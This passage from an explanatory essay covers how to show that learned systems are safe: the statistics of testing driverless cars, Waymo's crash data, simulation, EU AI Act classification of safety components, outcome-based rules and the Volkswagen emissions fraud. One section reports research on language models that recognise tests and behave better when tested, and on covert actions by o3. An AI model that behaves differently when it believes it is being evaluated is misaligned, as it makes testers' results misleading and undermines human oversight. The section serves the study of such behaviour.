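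The two NASA researchers also considered whether extrapolation could get round the problem. Developers normally repair a program after each failure, so its failure rate falls, and the trend might predict the rate after further repairs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

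Testing faster than real time is more promising for some products. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the tester could meet the NASA target in 1.3 years. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it can go almost no faster than real use. By this reasoning, a program that reads X-rays is much easier to test than a car, because a hospital's archive holds years of X-rays like those the program will read. Someone still has to know the right answer for each X-ray, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking answers often takes longer than producing them.

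Both 1993 papers were about hand-written software. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. Aviation authorities still accepted flight software, relying on reviews of the code against its requirements for the assurance that testing could not provide. Most of the evidence from such reviews is unavailable for a learned component, so approval has to depend more on testing.

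### What has to stay the same

The calculation treats p as a constant. This is reasonable only if the system does not change and the tests come from the conditions in which people will use it.

Frequent updates limit how many miles each version can drive. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week covers 275 million miles in 55 weeks, but if the maker installs a retrained detector every eight weeks, each version drives only 40 million. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate is 3 in 40 million, or 7.5 per 100 million miles, which is about seven times the human rate. The new version may well be nearly the same as the old one, but the maker needs separate evidence of this, because retraining can change a network's answers to any input.

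A change of surroundings can also make a test result misleading, even if the car stays the same. Suppose a car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on dry roads and 20 on snow. Its maker tests it in Arizona, finds a rate of about 0.5 and then sells it in a city where a tenth of all driving is on snow. The rate there is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.45, nearly five times the tested figure. More test miles in Arizona would have given a more precise estimate of the dry-road rate, but would not have revealed the higher rate on snow.

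In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Bishop (2016) wrote that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas added a requirement that is easy to forget, that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

### Evidence from before the first mile

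Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only how far a car has driven and what went wrong. Researchers at City, University of London objected that nobody develops a car like that. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list message from December 2025, one of them explained that they instead analyse how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

In a simplified case, a new car is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 2. Engineers who think the two equally likely need 196 million miles without a death to become 95 per cent sure that the car is good. If design reviews and track tests have already made them 90 per cent sure, they need only 50 million.

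Earlier evidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, if the 90 per cent is justified. That figure rests on evidence such as specifications and inspection, which is weak for learned components because their specifications consist of examples and inspecting them explains little. According to the same message, strong claims are still hard to prove, and confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. The group's later work covers changes to the car or its use.

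Bishop suggested counting crashes rather than deaths. Crashes are nearly 200 times as common, and driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most crashes from killing anyone. The suggestion assumes that crashes of driverless cars turn deadly about as often as those of human drivers. A car that never had minor collisions but occasionally failed to see a motorcycle at full speed would look excellent on this measure. A large enough fleet can show whether real driverless cars are like that.

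### A fleet that has driven the distance

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project became Waymo, a driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that looked impossible in 2016. They drove those miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

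| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row works out at about three Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small count, but even nine, roughly the upper end of its 95 per cent interval, would be far below 58. Serious crashes also make up a smaller share of Waymo's injury crashes than of human drivers', so there is no sign that its cars avoid minor crashes but have serious ones instead.

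Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers is harder than it looks. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving, describes a method. Its human benchmark uses police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100, and a company that tracks only its own car gets the second figure.

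Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This correction is uncertain and may differ between cities. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a partly independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US road safety research body, supports the same conclusion. The researchers used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported. They had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The results by city ranged from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Other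 companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is a persistent critic of such comparisons. The objections in *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) include changing software, the role of remote staff, weak human baselines, miles driven without passengers, and the risk to others when the cars stop or brake for no reason.

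Empty cars can't explain much of the fall in injury crashes. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven with nobody in the car, and an absent passenger cannot be hurt. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. Crashes that injured pedestrians, who can be hurt whether or not the car is empty, fell by 93 per cent.

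The point about risks to others is harder to dismiss. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because the police data also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. If a Waymo car brakes for a shadow and two other cars collide behind it, the comparison misses the crash. It also misses similar crashes triggered by human drivers, and nobody seems to know which are more common.

The objection about software restates the first condition. Waymo pools the miles of all its versions and acknowledges that separating them would weaken the statistics. The second condition also matters, because none of the five areas has much snow and the company does not yet have enough freeway miles to report on them. Koopman adds that Waymo's results, which he considers overstated, are not evidence about other companies' cars. This follows from the arithmetic, since each maker has its own p.

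Waymo's fleet has driven too few miles to show whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers, as the company accepts. At the national human rate, 271 million miles would bring about three deaths, so the fleet would only just reach the threshold if it had no deaths at all. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. Waymo could hardly have prevented that, but its comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman* puts the shortfall at about a billion miles, which may be too pessimistic if the cars are much safer than people. With two deaths, the upper bound on the fleet's death rate would fall to the national human rate at about 580 million miles. A fleet whose true death rate was 80 per cent below the human rate would have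 an 87 per cent chance of driving that far with two or fewer deaths.

Waymo's cars seem to have been considerably safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate. But the company collected nearly all the evidence for this in service, with the public in and around the cars. If an authority had required that evidence before approval, Waymo could not have provided it. Waymo treats crash figures as a later check, and uses other methods, including a safety case, to decide whether to release each new version of its software.

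### Simulated miles

Simulation is the obvious way to get the numbers earlier, and for crewless ships it is the proposed alternative to explanation. A simulated car can skip the uneventful miles. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once every 2 million miles. A team simulates this event 100,000 times, varying the child's speed, the light and the position of the van, and the car never hits the child. By the rule of three, the chance of a collision in such an event is at most 3 in 100,000. Since the event happens 50 times per 100 million miles, this means at most 0.0015 such collisions over that distance. To encounter the event 100,000 times on real roads, the car would have to drive 200 billion miles.

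The team can repeat this for each dangerous situation and add up the results. The total is meaningful only if the list of situations is nearly complete, the frequencies come from real roads, and the simulated car behaves as the real one would. The first requirement is the problem of the missing specification again. The third depends on the simulator, which all 100,000 runs share. If it makes children slightly too easy to see, every run is biased in the same direction, and another million runs will not correct the error.

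Waymo has used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of crash that people cause, but reconstructions of human drivers' crashes cannot include those that only a machine would cause.

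The detector, the software that identifies objects from sensor data, is the part of a car that developers most need to test and the hardest to simulate. Many simulators leave out the sensors and give the planning software a list of objects with their positions and speeds. This tests the planner, but it assumes that the detector is perfect or makes only the mistakes that somebody wrote into the simulator. To test the detector, the simulator has to produce what the sensors would have measured. A camera image depends on glare, dirt on the lens and movement during the exposure. Some of a lidar's light reflects off raindrops, and some passes through windows. Radar waves bounce off crash barriers and produce false detections of cars.

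People also cannot judge by eye whether a simulated image is good enough, because networks react to details that people overlook. An image can look realistic to an engineer and still be easier or harder for the detector than the real scene. A better check is to film a real scene, rebuild it in the simulator, run the same detector on both and compare which people it finds. If the results agree over many scenes, there is some reason to trust the simulator on similar ones. But teams cannot make this comparison for scenes they cannot film, such as the child in front of a fast car, which are the ones they most need the simulator for.

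The European Union's 2022 rules on approving fully automated vehicles accept simulation as part of the evidence if the manufacturer first shows that the simulation is credible. This includes assessing how closely the results match physical tests, whether the code and data are sound, and whether the simulator suits the operational domain. Simulation therefore still requires real driving, but much less than the hundreds of millions of miles in the RAND table.

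### Models that recognise a test

A newer problem is that some language models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently when they do. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar in emissions tests because engineers had written software to do it, whereas in language models the tendency comes from training, apparently without anyone having intended it.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit.

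There is evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise a test, which can make test results misleading. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop acting covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and further experiments showed that such reasoning made covert actions rarer, so the researchers could not rule out that it caused part of the improvement.

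A model that recognises tests undermines the rule of three more than an ordinary distribution shift does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real cases, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. Testers will then measure a rate of 0.1 per cent. If it recognises every test, they will measure zero however many tests they run, and the rule's upper limit, 3/n, will shrink towards zero while the real rate stays at 1 per cent. They could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognises a test, but its written remarks give only a lower limit on that frequency, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

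A pedestrian detector may do worse on the road than on the test track because the images differ, but nobody has reported one that does better on the track because it recognises that it is being tested. That problem is specific to models that take in a description of their whole situation and can draw conclusions from it.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real use, or they can suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic tried the second method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. The first method is limited by how well testers can imitate real situations. To test whether a model would misuse access to a power station's controls, they have to build a simulation realistic enough to go undetected by a model trained on a great deal of text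 about real power stations.

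## "Safety component" and "intended purpose" in European Union law

Inspection and testing cost money, so a law has to specify which systems need them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does this largely through the concept of a safety component, which comes from product-safety law. Most of the Act's requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, must manage risks, use training and test data that meet quality criteria, keep records, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness.

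### Two routes to high risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways in which a system can become high-risk. One is to appear on a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification. These are mostly stand-alone systems. The other way runs through products and has two conditions:

1. The system is itself a product under one of the safety laws in Annex I, which cover machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices, cars, aircraft and more, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product.
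2. That law requires a third-party conformity assessment for the product, in which an independent organisation takes part in the checks.

The second condition relies on a judgement that legislators made about the product, often before it contained any AI. EU product law has eight basic assessment procedures, called modules and lettered A to H. Module A is meant for simple products that pose little risk, and the maker does the checking alone. Most of the others involve a notified body, which is a testing organisation that a government has authorised. If the law covering a product allows module A without further conditions, an AI system inside the product cannot become high-risk by this route. According to the European Commission, the Act does not change a product's risk profile.

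That is reasonable if a new part rarely makes a product much more dangerous, and the statute relies on the component assumption here. But a learned component can turn a machine that stays where its operator puts it into one that moves among people, without changing the machine's legal class.

High-risk status also doesn't guarantee that an outsider will examine the system. For some products, the maker may skip the notified body if it has followed harmonised standards (technical standards officially recognised by the EU). Using this option doesn't change the high-risk status of the AI system inside. Since 2026 the Act has expressly confirmed the option, provided that the standards also cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

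In one respect, the Act is less component-based than the term "safety component" suggests. Under the draft guidelines, assessors should evaluate a safety component as part of the product's overall safety assessment, even if the provider also sells the component separately.

### The definition before and after July 2026

Under Article 3(14) of the original Act, a component was a safety component if it fulfilled a "safety function" for the product, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangered the health and safety of people or property. The European Commission treats the first as a test of intent and the second as a test of consequences, and applies them to a range of examples.

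| AI system | Does its provider intend it to prevent harm? | Could its failure hurt someone? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Door timing in a lift, meant for efficiency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lane assistance, meant for the driver's comfort | No | Yes | Yes |
| Burner control in a gas appliance, meant to save fuel | No | Depends on the appliance | Only if it could |
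| Heating schedule based on a household's habits | No | No | No |
| Music recommendations in a toy | No | No | No |

The gas burner shows how much the second test depends on the rest of the product. The burner control is a safety component if, given the appliance's design, a fault in the control could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. A maker could therefore take the control out of the category by adding a conventional cut-off that works without it, which is sensible for a law to encourage. This dependence also means that nobody can classify the control without first analysing the whole appliance.

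The Commission's notion of failure includes missed detections, false alarms, late outputs and gradual drift. Unlike ISO 26262, it therefore covers a detector that misses a person even though nothing in it is broken. A purely theoretical possibility of failure is not enough.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition with effect from 27 July 2026. It keeps both tests and adds that a component fulfils a safety function where its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the first test now depends expressly on what the provider writes.

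The new paragraph 1a of Article 6 excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b, also new, overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

The European Parliament and Council changed the definition to make it clearer. In recital 7 of the regulation's preamble, they state that providers could not tell whether the old definition covered their systems, and that it risked making too many of them high-risk. But in May 2026 industriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing, mining and energy unions, warned Parliament's negotiator that any further narrowing could amount to "de facto deregulation" of systems that affect workers' safety.

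The adopted text seems to have narrowed the definition very little. Paragraph 1a is close to a tautology, because it removes only systems that have nothing to do with safety, and the failure test now appears in the Act twice. The Commission had already interpreted the old wording almost the same way in its draft guidelines, two months before the change took effect.

Two points remain unclear. The definition covers danger to property, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety, so an optimiser that could wreck a warehouse's stock without hurting anyone might no longer be covered. Article 6(1) also still refers to systems "intended to be used as a safety component", so an optimiser's provider could argue that it never intended that use. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, that argument fails because the failure test applies regardless of intent. But the guidelines are not binding,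 and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission has promised the final version by the end of 2026.

### The new dates

The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply to the stand-alone uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to systems in products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators explained that standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission's guidelines were also late, and more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic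 than real" and says that they only give the EU more time.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a maker who has lawfully sold a single unit before that date can go on selling identical ones without a new certificate. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.

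This ties compliance entirely to design time, which is awkward for learned components. The amendment does not settle whether retraining a detector is a significant change of design when its purpose and architecture stay the same. The Act treats changes agreed in advance separately.

### Machinery leaves the directly applicable regime

The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in Section B, which has included cars and aircraft from the start. One of them is Article 6(1), which contains the rule for classifying AI systems in these products as high-risk. A pedestrian detector in a car can therefore be high-risk under the Act without having to meet the Act's requirements, which apply to it only through later rules under vehicle law.

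The 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid regulating the same thing twice. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, gives the example of a machine with an anti-collision device or a camera system that detects people. Such a machine would have come under both the AI Act and the new Machinery Regulation. In principle, its maker will no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

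That benefit is probably smaller than it sounds. For Section A products, the Act already includes its requirements in the assessment under the product's own law, and it lets makers handle AI risks within their existing risk and quality management. For this reason, Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the move was unnecessary.

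The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers from the legislators. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani describe the time until then as a limbo for workers. But the AI Act's own requirements for systems in products will not apply before that date either, so the limbo comes from their postponement. If the Commission meets its deadline, moving machinery to Section B will not have caused any delay.

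The unions have better reason to worry about what the new rules will contain. The delegated acts must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list omits Article 26, which requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The Commission must also ensure protection "consistent with" the Act's, which leaves some room for judgement. industriAll Europe asked for a binding clause against any reduction in protection, and asked whether the Commission had studied the effects on worker safety. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, but as Ståhl and Romani point out, a standard cannot create a protection that the law doesn't require.

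### "Self-evolving behaviour"

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) explains that the regulation mostly avoids the term "AI" and refers instead to autonomy and evolving behaviour. The European Parliament lists six categories for which third-party assessment is compulsory. Four are conventional, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two are safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. For a second list of machines, makers can avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards.

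It is disputed whether a learned component with frozen weights is "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, thinks it can be. On its reading, what counts is the capability to adapt behaviour on the basis of earlier learning, whether or not the learning continues after sale. Intertek notes that only a small share of AI applications keep learning in use. If the phrase covered only those, the two categories would be nearly empty, which is a fair argument for the broad reading. (Intertek also has a commercial interest in it, because more machines would then need assessment.)

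The wording favours the narrow reading. A frozen detector gives different answers to different images, but a thermostat also responds differently to different temperatures, and nobody would call it self-evolving. Another passage of the regulation, which IBF Solutions quotes, requires makers to consider hazards foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, which suggests change after the sale. Similarly, Mahler's example of machine learning is a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles by learning from past encounters.

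The purpose of the rule supports the opposite reading. Outside assessment makes sense for a detector whose maker cannot fully specify or explain it, and freezing the weights does not make the detector easier to explain. No court has had to decide the question, since the regulation does not yet apply. The ETUC itself supported the phrase during the 2022 negotiations because it seemed more precise than the alternative.

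The answer matters beyond the Machinery Regulation, because under the AI Act a safety component is high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, a frozen detector does not trigger that assessment, so many machines with frozen detectors would fall outside the high-risk class. The AI requirements that the Commission has to write by 2028 cover only high-risk systems, so they would not apply to these machines either.

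### Three cases in a warehouse

Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift with an AI system that detects an imminent collision and applies the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system does not recognise the person, and the driver has to brake. The system is clearly a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Even if its maker sold it as a convenience for drivers, the failure test would cover it, as it covers lane assistance. They fear that a still narrower definition could exclude AI-supported braking, but the present wording gives little reason for that fear.

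The second condition, third-party assessment of the product, is the weak point. An ordinary forklift is in none of the four conventional categories. If its maker builds in a frozen detector and the narrow reading of "self-evolving" is right, the forklift probably needs no third-party assessment, in which case the detector is not high-risk. The same detector would be high-risk in a car, because cars need type approval from an authority.

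Suppose the warehouse also has driverless trucks, and a learned program chooses their routes to save time. It sends several trucks down one aisle at the change of shift, and one of them hits a worker. The program's stated purpose is optimisation, so it has no safety function. It can still be a safety component under paragraph 1b, but only if the collision results from its "failure or malfunctioning".

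A malfunction is easy to show if the cause was a wrong map or a late instruction. It is harder to show if the program found the fastest routes, as its makers wanted, but nobody had included the shift change in its objective. The Commission's draft treats a comparable system, which directs crop spraying to use less chemical, as a possible safety component because it might not adequately account for people nearby. By that standard, a route program that does not account for people has malfunctioned even if it achieves its objective. This seems the better reading, though it rests on one example in a non-binding draft.

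Even that reading would not cover some collisions. The route program may allow a speed that is safe with the old brakes, and the brakes may work as specified, but a truck with a heavier load may need more room to stop than either supplier assumed. The law depends on identifying the component whose failure caused the danger, which may not be possible in an accident like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, where every part met its requirements.

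Even if the route program is a safety component under paragraph 1b, it may not be high-risk, because it may not meet the third-party assessment condition. The two machine-learning categories in the Machinery Regulation cover only systems that ensure safety functions, and a program that merely saves time does not appear to ensure one. Lifts, by contrast, need outside assessment whatever software they contain, so a program that times a lift's doors for efficiency would be high-risk.

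The third case is a general assistant, a language model on the control panel of a packing machine that answers operators' questions. User assistance is one of the excluded purposes. But if an operator asks how to clear a jam and the assistant leaves out the step of switching off the power, that wrong output counts as a failure, and the operator could lose a hand. However, the injury also depends on what the operator does, and the Commission wants to take into account how much influence a system has over the hazard. An assistant that can only quote the manual has little influence, but paragraph 1b would very likely apply to one that can restart the conveyor, because it has a great deal.

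Intended purpose is also a poor guide to a model that has no single use. The general part of the European Commission's draft addresses this by providing that if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. This makes it harder to avoid the rules by careful wording, but it still classifies the system by how people describe it. The models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code would have had the same stated purpose before and after the fine-tuning.

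The maker of the packing machine usually buys the model from another company. Under Article 25 of the Act, the supplier of a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. But Article 25 does not apply directly to Section B products, and it is not among the articles that the delegated acts for machinery must reflect. The developer of a general-purpose model has some separate duties to inform companies that build on it, but a machine maker that wants to test the model more closely may have to negotiate for access.

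## Outcome-based rules: performance standards and liability

Whether the warehouse route program counts as a safety component depends on whether its failure could cause a collision. A limit on how often the trucks injure people would avoid that question, because it would apply whether the fault lay in the route program, the brakes or the interaction between the two. Outcome-based regulation sets a required result like this one and lets the maker choose how to achieve it, whereas a prescriptive rule specifies how the maker must design or build the product.

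Outcome-based rules take two forms. Under a performance standard, an authority sets the required result in advance and checks whether the product achieves it, before sale, during use or both. Liability makes a firm pay for harm its product has caused, which gives the firm a reason to prevent harm by whatever means works best.

A limit on exhaust emissions is a classic performance standard. A car maker can meet it by changing the fuel mixture, making the car lighter or fitting pollution controls, as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* explains. Firms know more about their products than regulators do, so this freedom should make compliance cheaper. US presidents of both parties have encouraged agencies to use such standards.

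Outcome-based rules look even better suited to learned components. An authority can measure a car's crashes without having a full specification of its detector or understanding the network's weights. The rules also still apply if the maker switches to a different kind of network.

In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, warned that the case for performance standards remains largely theoretical. He argued that they work poorly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. These standards also differ in how close the required result is to the real goal. The one-second limit for the blade's brake is a performance standard because it allows any design of brake that meets it, but it applies to a component, while the goal is to protect hands. Only a standard for the whole product avoids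 inferring the product's safety from its parts.

### A metric, a check and a threshold

Every performance standard needs something to measure, a way to measure it and an acceptable value. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes two standards that have all three, one for toys in Canada and one for generative AI in China. The last row of the table shows a simple standard that a government might try for driverless cars.

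| Product | Metric | Check | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft toy | How fast the outer fabric burns | Hold a sample at 45 degrees to a flame | Fails if it ignites within 1 second and the flame travels 127 mm in 7 seconds or less |
| Chatbot | Share of questions it refuses | At least 500 test questions it should refuse and 500 it should answer | Refuses at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second |
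| Driverless car | Deaths per mile | Count them on the road | The human rate |

A performance standard's metric has to include everything that matters. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) calls the failure to do this tunnel vision. US regulators once required medicine bottles that children could not open. Adults struggled with them too, and many left them open, which made poisoning more likely. Early air bags had to protect a crash-test dummy the size of an average man, and they endangered children and smaller adults. In both cases regulators later added the missing requirement.

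The Chinese standard avoids one such mistake by testing for both too few refusals and too many, since a chatbot that refused everything would pass the first test but fail the second. A death rate for driverless cars misses some harms. A car that stopped whenever it was unsure would kill few people but might block an ambulance. Developers of learned systems may unintentionally make such omissions worse if they train many versions and keep the one with the best score, because this favours versions that do well on the metric at the expense of anything it leaves out.

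The second difficulty with outcome-based rules is checking whether a product meets them. A flammability standard for cloth can be checked in seconds by burning a sample, but showing that self-driving cars have a low death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Some language models can also recognise when they are being tested, so their test results may not reflect how they behave in ordinary use.

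The threshold is partly a political choice. People agree that a doll should not catch fire, but they disagree about whether a driverless car should be as safe as the average driver, a good driver or the best driver. The Chinese threshold lets a chatbot answer one forbidden question in twenty, which may be tolerable for rude jokes but far too lax for instructions for making poison.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

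The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

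A driverless car can make the roads safer and still crash more often than a careful driver. Suppose drunk, distracted and reckless drivers account for 10 per cent of all miles and 40 per cent of crashes. The other drivers then have 60 per cent of the crashes in 90 per cent of the miles, so their crash rate is a third below the average. A driverless car with a crash rate 20 per cent below the average would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful ones.

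The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out ten draft principles. Among other things, vehicles should obey traffic law, respond to hazards in good time, behave predictably and drive themselves only within the limits of their design. The department considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it because British trials will be too small for some years to produce statistically significant results, police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and collision figures arrive too late for a decision about authorisation.

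Britain's transport department proposes to test how self-driving vehicles behave. It reasons that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have already adapted the framework that examiners use for human learners. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, and its benchmark is a driver good enough to train as an examiner.

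This is practical, but it replaces an outcome with something closer to a driving test, and we learn much less about a network from a short drive than we do about a person. A network may handle fifty junctions perfectly and misread the fifty-first because of the light. The department will also accept evidence from simulation and test tracks, which is helpful but also limited.

The Act partly makes up for this later by requiring the Secretary of State for Transport to monitor authorised vehicles and publish a yearly report on whether they are achieving the two aims. The second aim is easier to check, since ordinary crash statistics describe average drivers. To check the first, the government needs the crash rate of sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers, which those statistics do not separate out. The Waymo results that the department cites have the same limitation, because their human benchmark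 includes bad drivers.

Very little of this is in effect, so the standard is still a detailed proposal with no track record. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, and the consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In June the department had not yet consulted on the details of authorisation. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

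### Volkswagen and the published test

US emissions rules had a clear metric, a laboratory test and a numerical limit, and Volkswagen evaded them for years. In 2006 its engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. They concluded that they could not comply with an engine that would also sell well, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

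The official test ran the car through a published sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. Volkswagen's software detected the sequence and ran the emission controls fully, then cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. When parts began to fail around 2012, engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and added the angle of the steering wheel to help detect a test. Volkswagen installed the change in cars already sold and told regulators it was an improvement.

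Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found a discrepancy that the authorities' own tests had not revealed. A non-profit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid for the work, and the researchers published the results in March 2014. Volkswagen gave false explanations for another 18 months. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused the company on 18 September 2015 and a week later announced that it would screen for such software, as the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records. About 590,000 cars in the United States contained the software. Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to pay $2.8 billion in criminal and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth more than $15 billion.

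This was fraud, which can defeat any kind of rule, and US law already banned such devices. But the EPA had seen something very similar before. In the 1990s the makers of heavy truck engines programmed them to meet the limits at the speeds and loads used in the test, and to save fuel instead on long drives. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, report that these trucks emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The makers denied installing illegal devices and settled for $83 million in 1998. Coglianese and Nash conclude that performance rules can only work as well as the tests used to enforce them.

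Coglianese distinguishes fraud from "teaching to the test", in which a firm meets the letter of a standard but misses its purpose. Developers of learned systems can teach to the test without being dishonest. If an authority publishes 200 traffic scenarios, developers will train on them, and a car may learn those 200 better than the traffic they represent. Against both problems, the authority can keep some tests secret, vary them, and measure products in ordinary use. Volkswagen's settlement required road tests with the type of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating.

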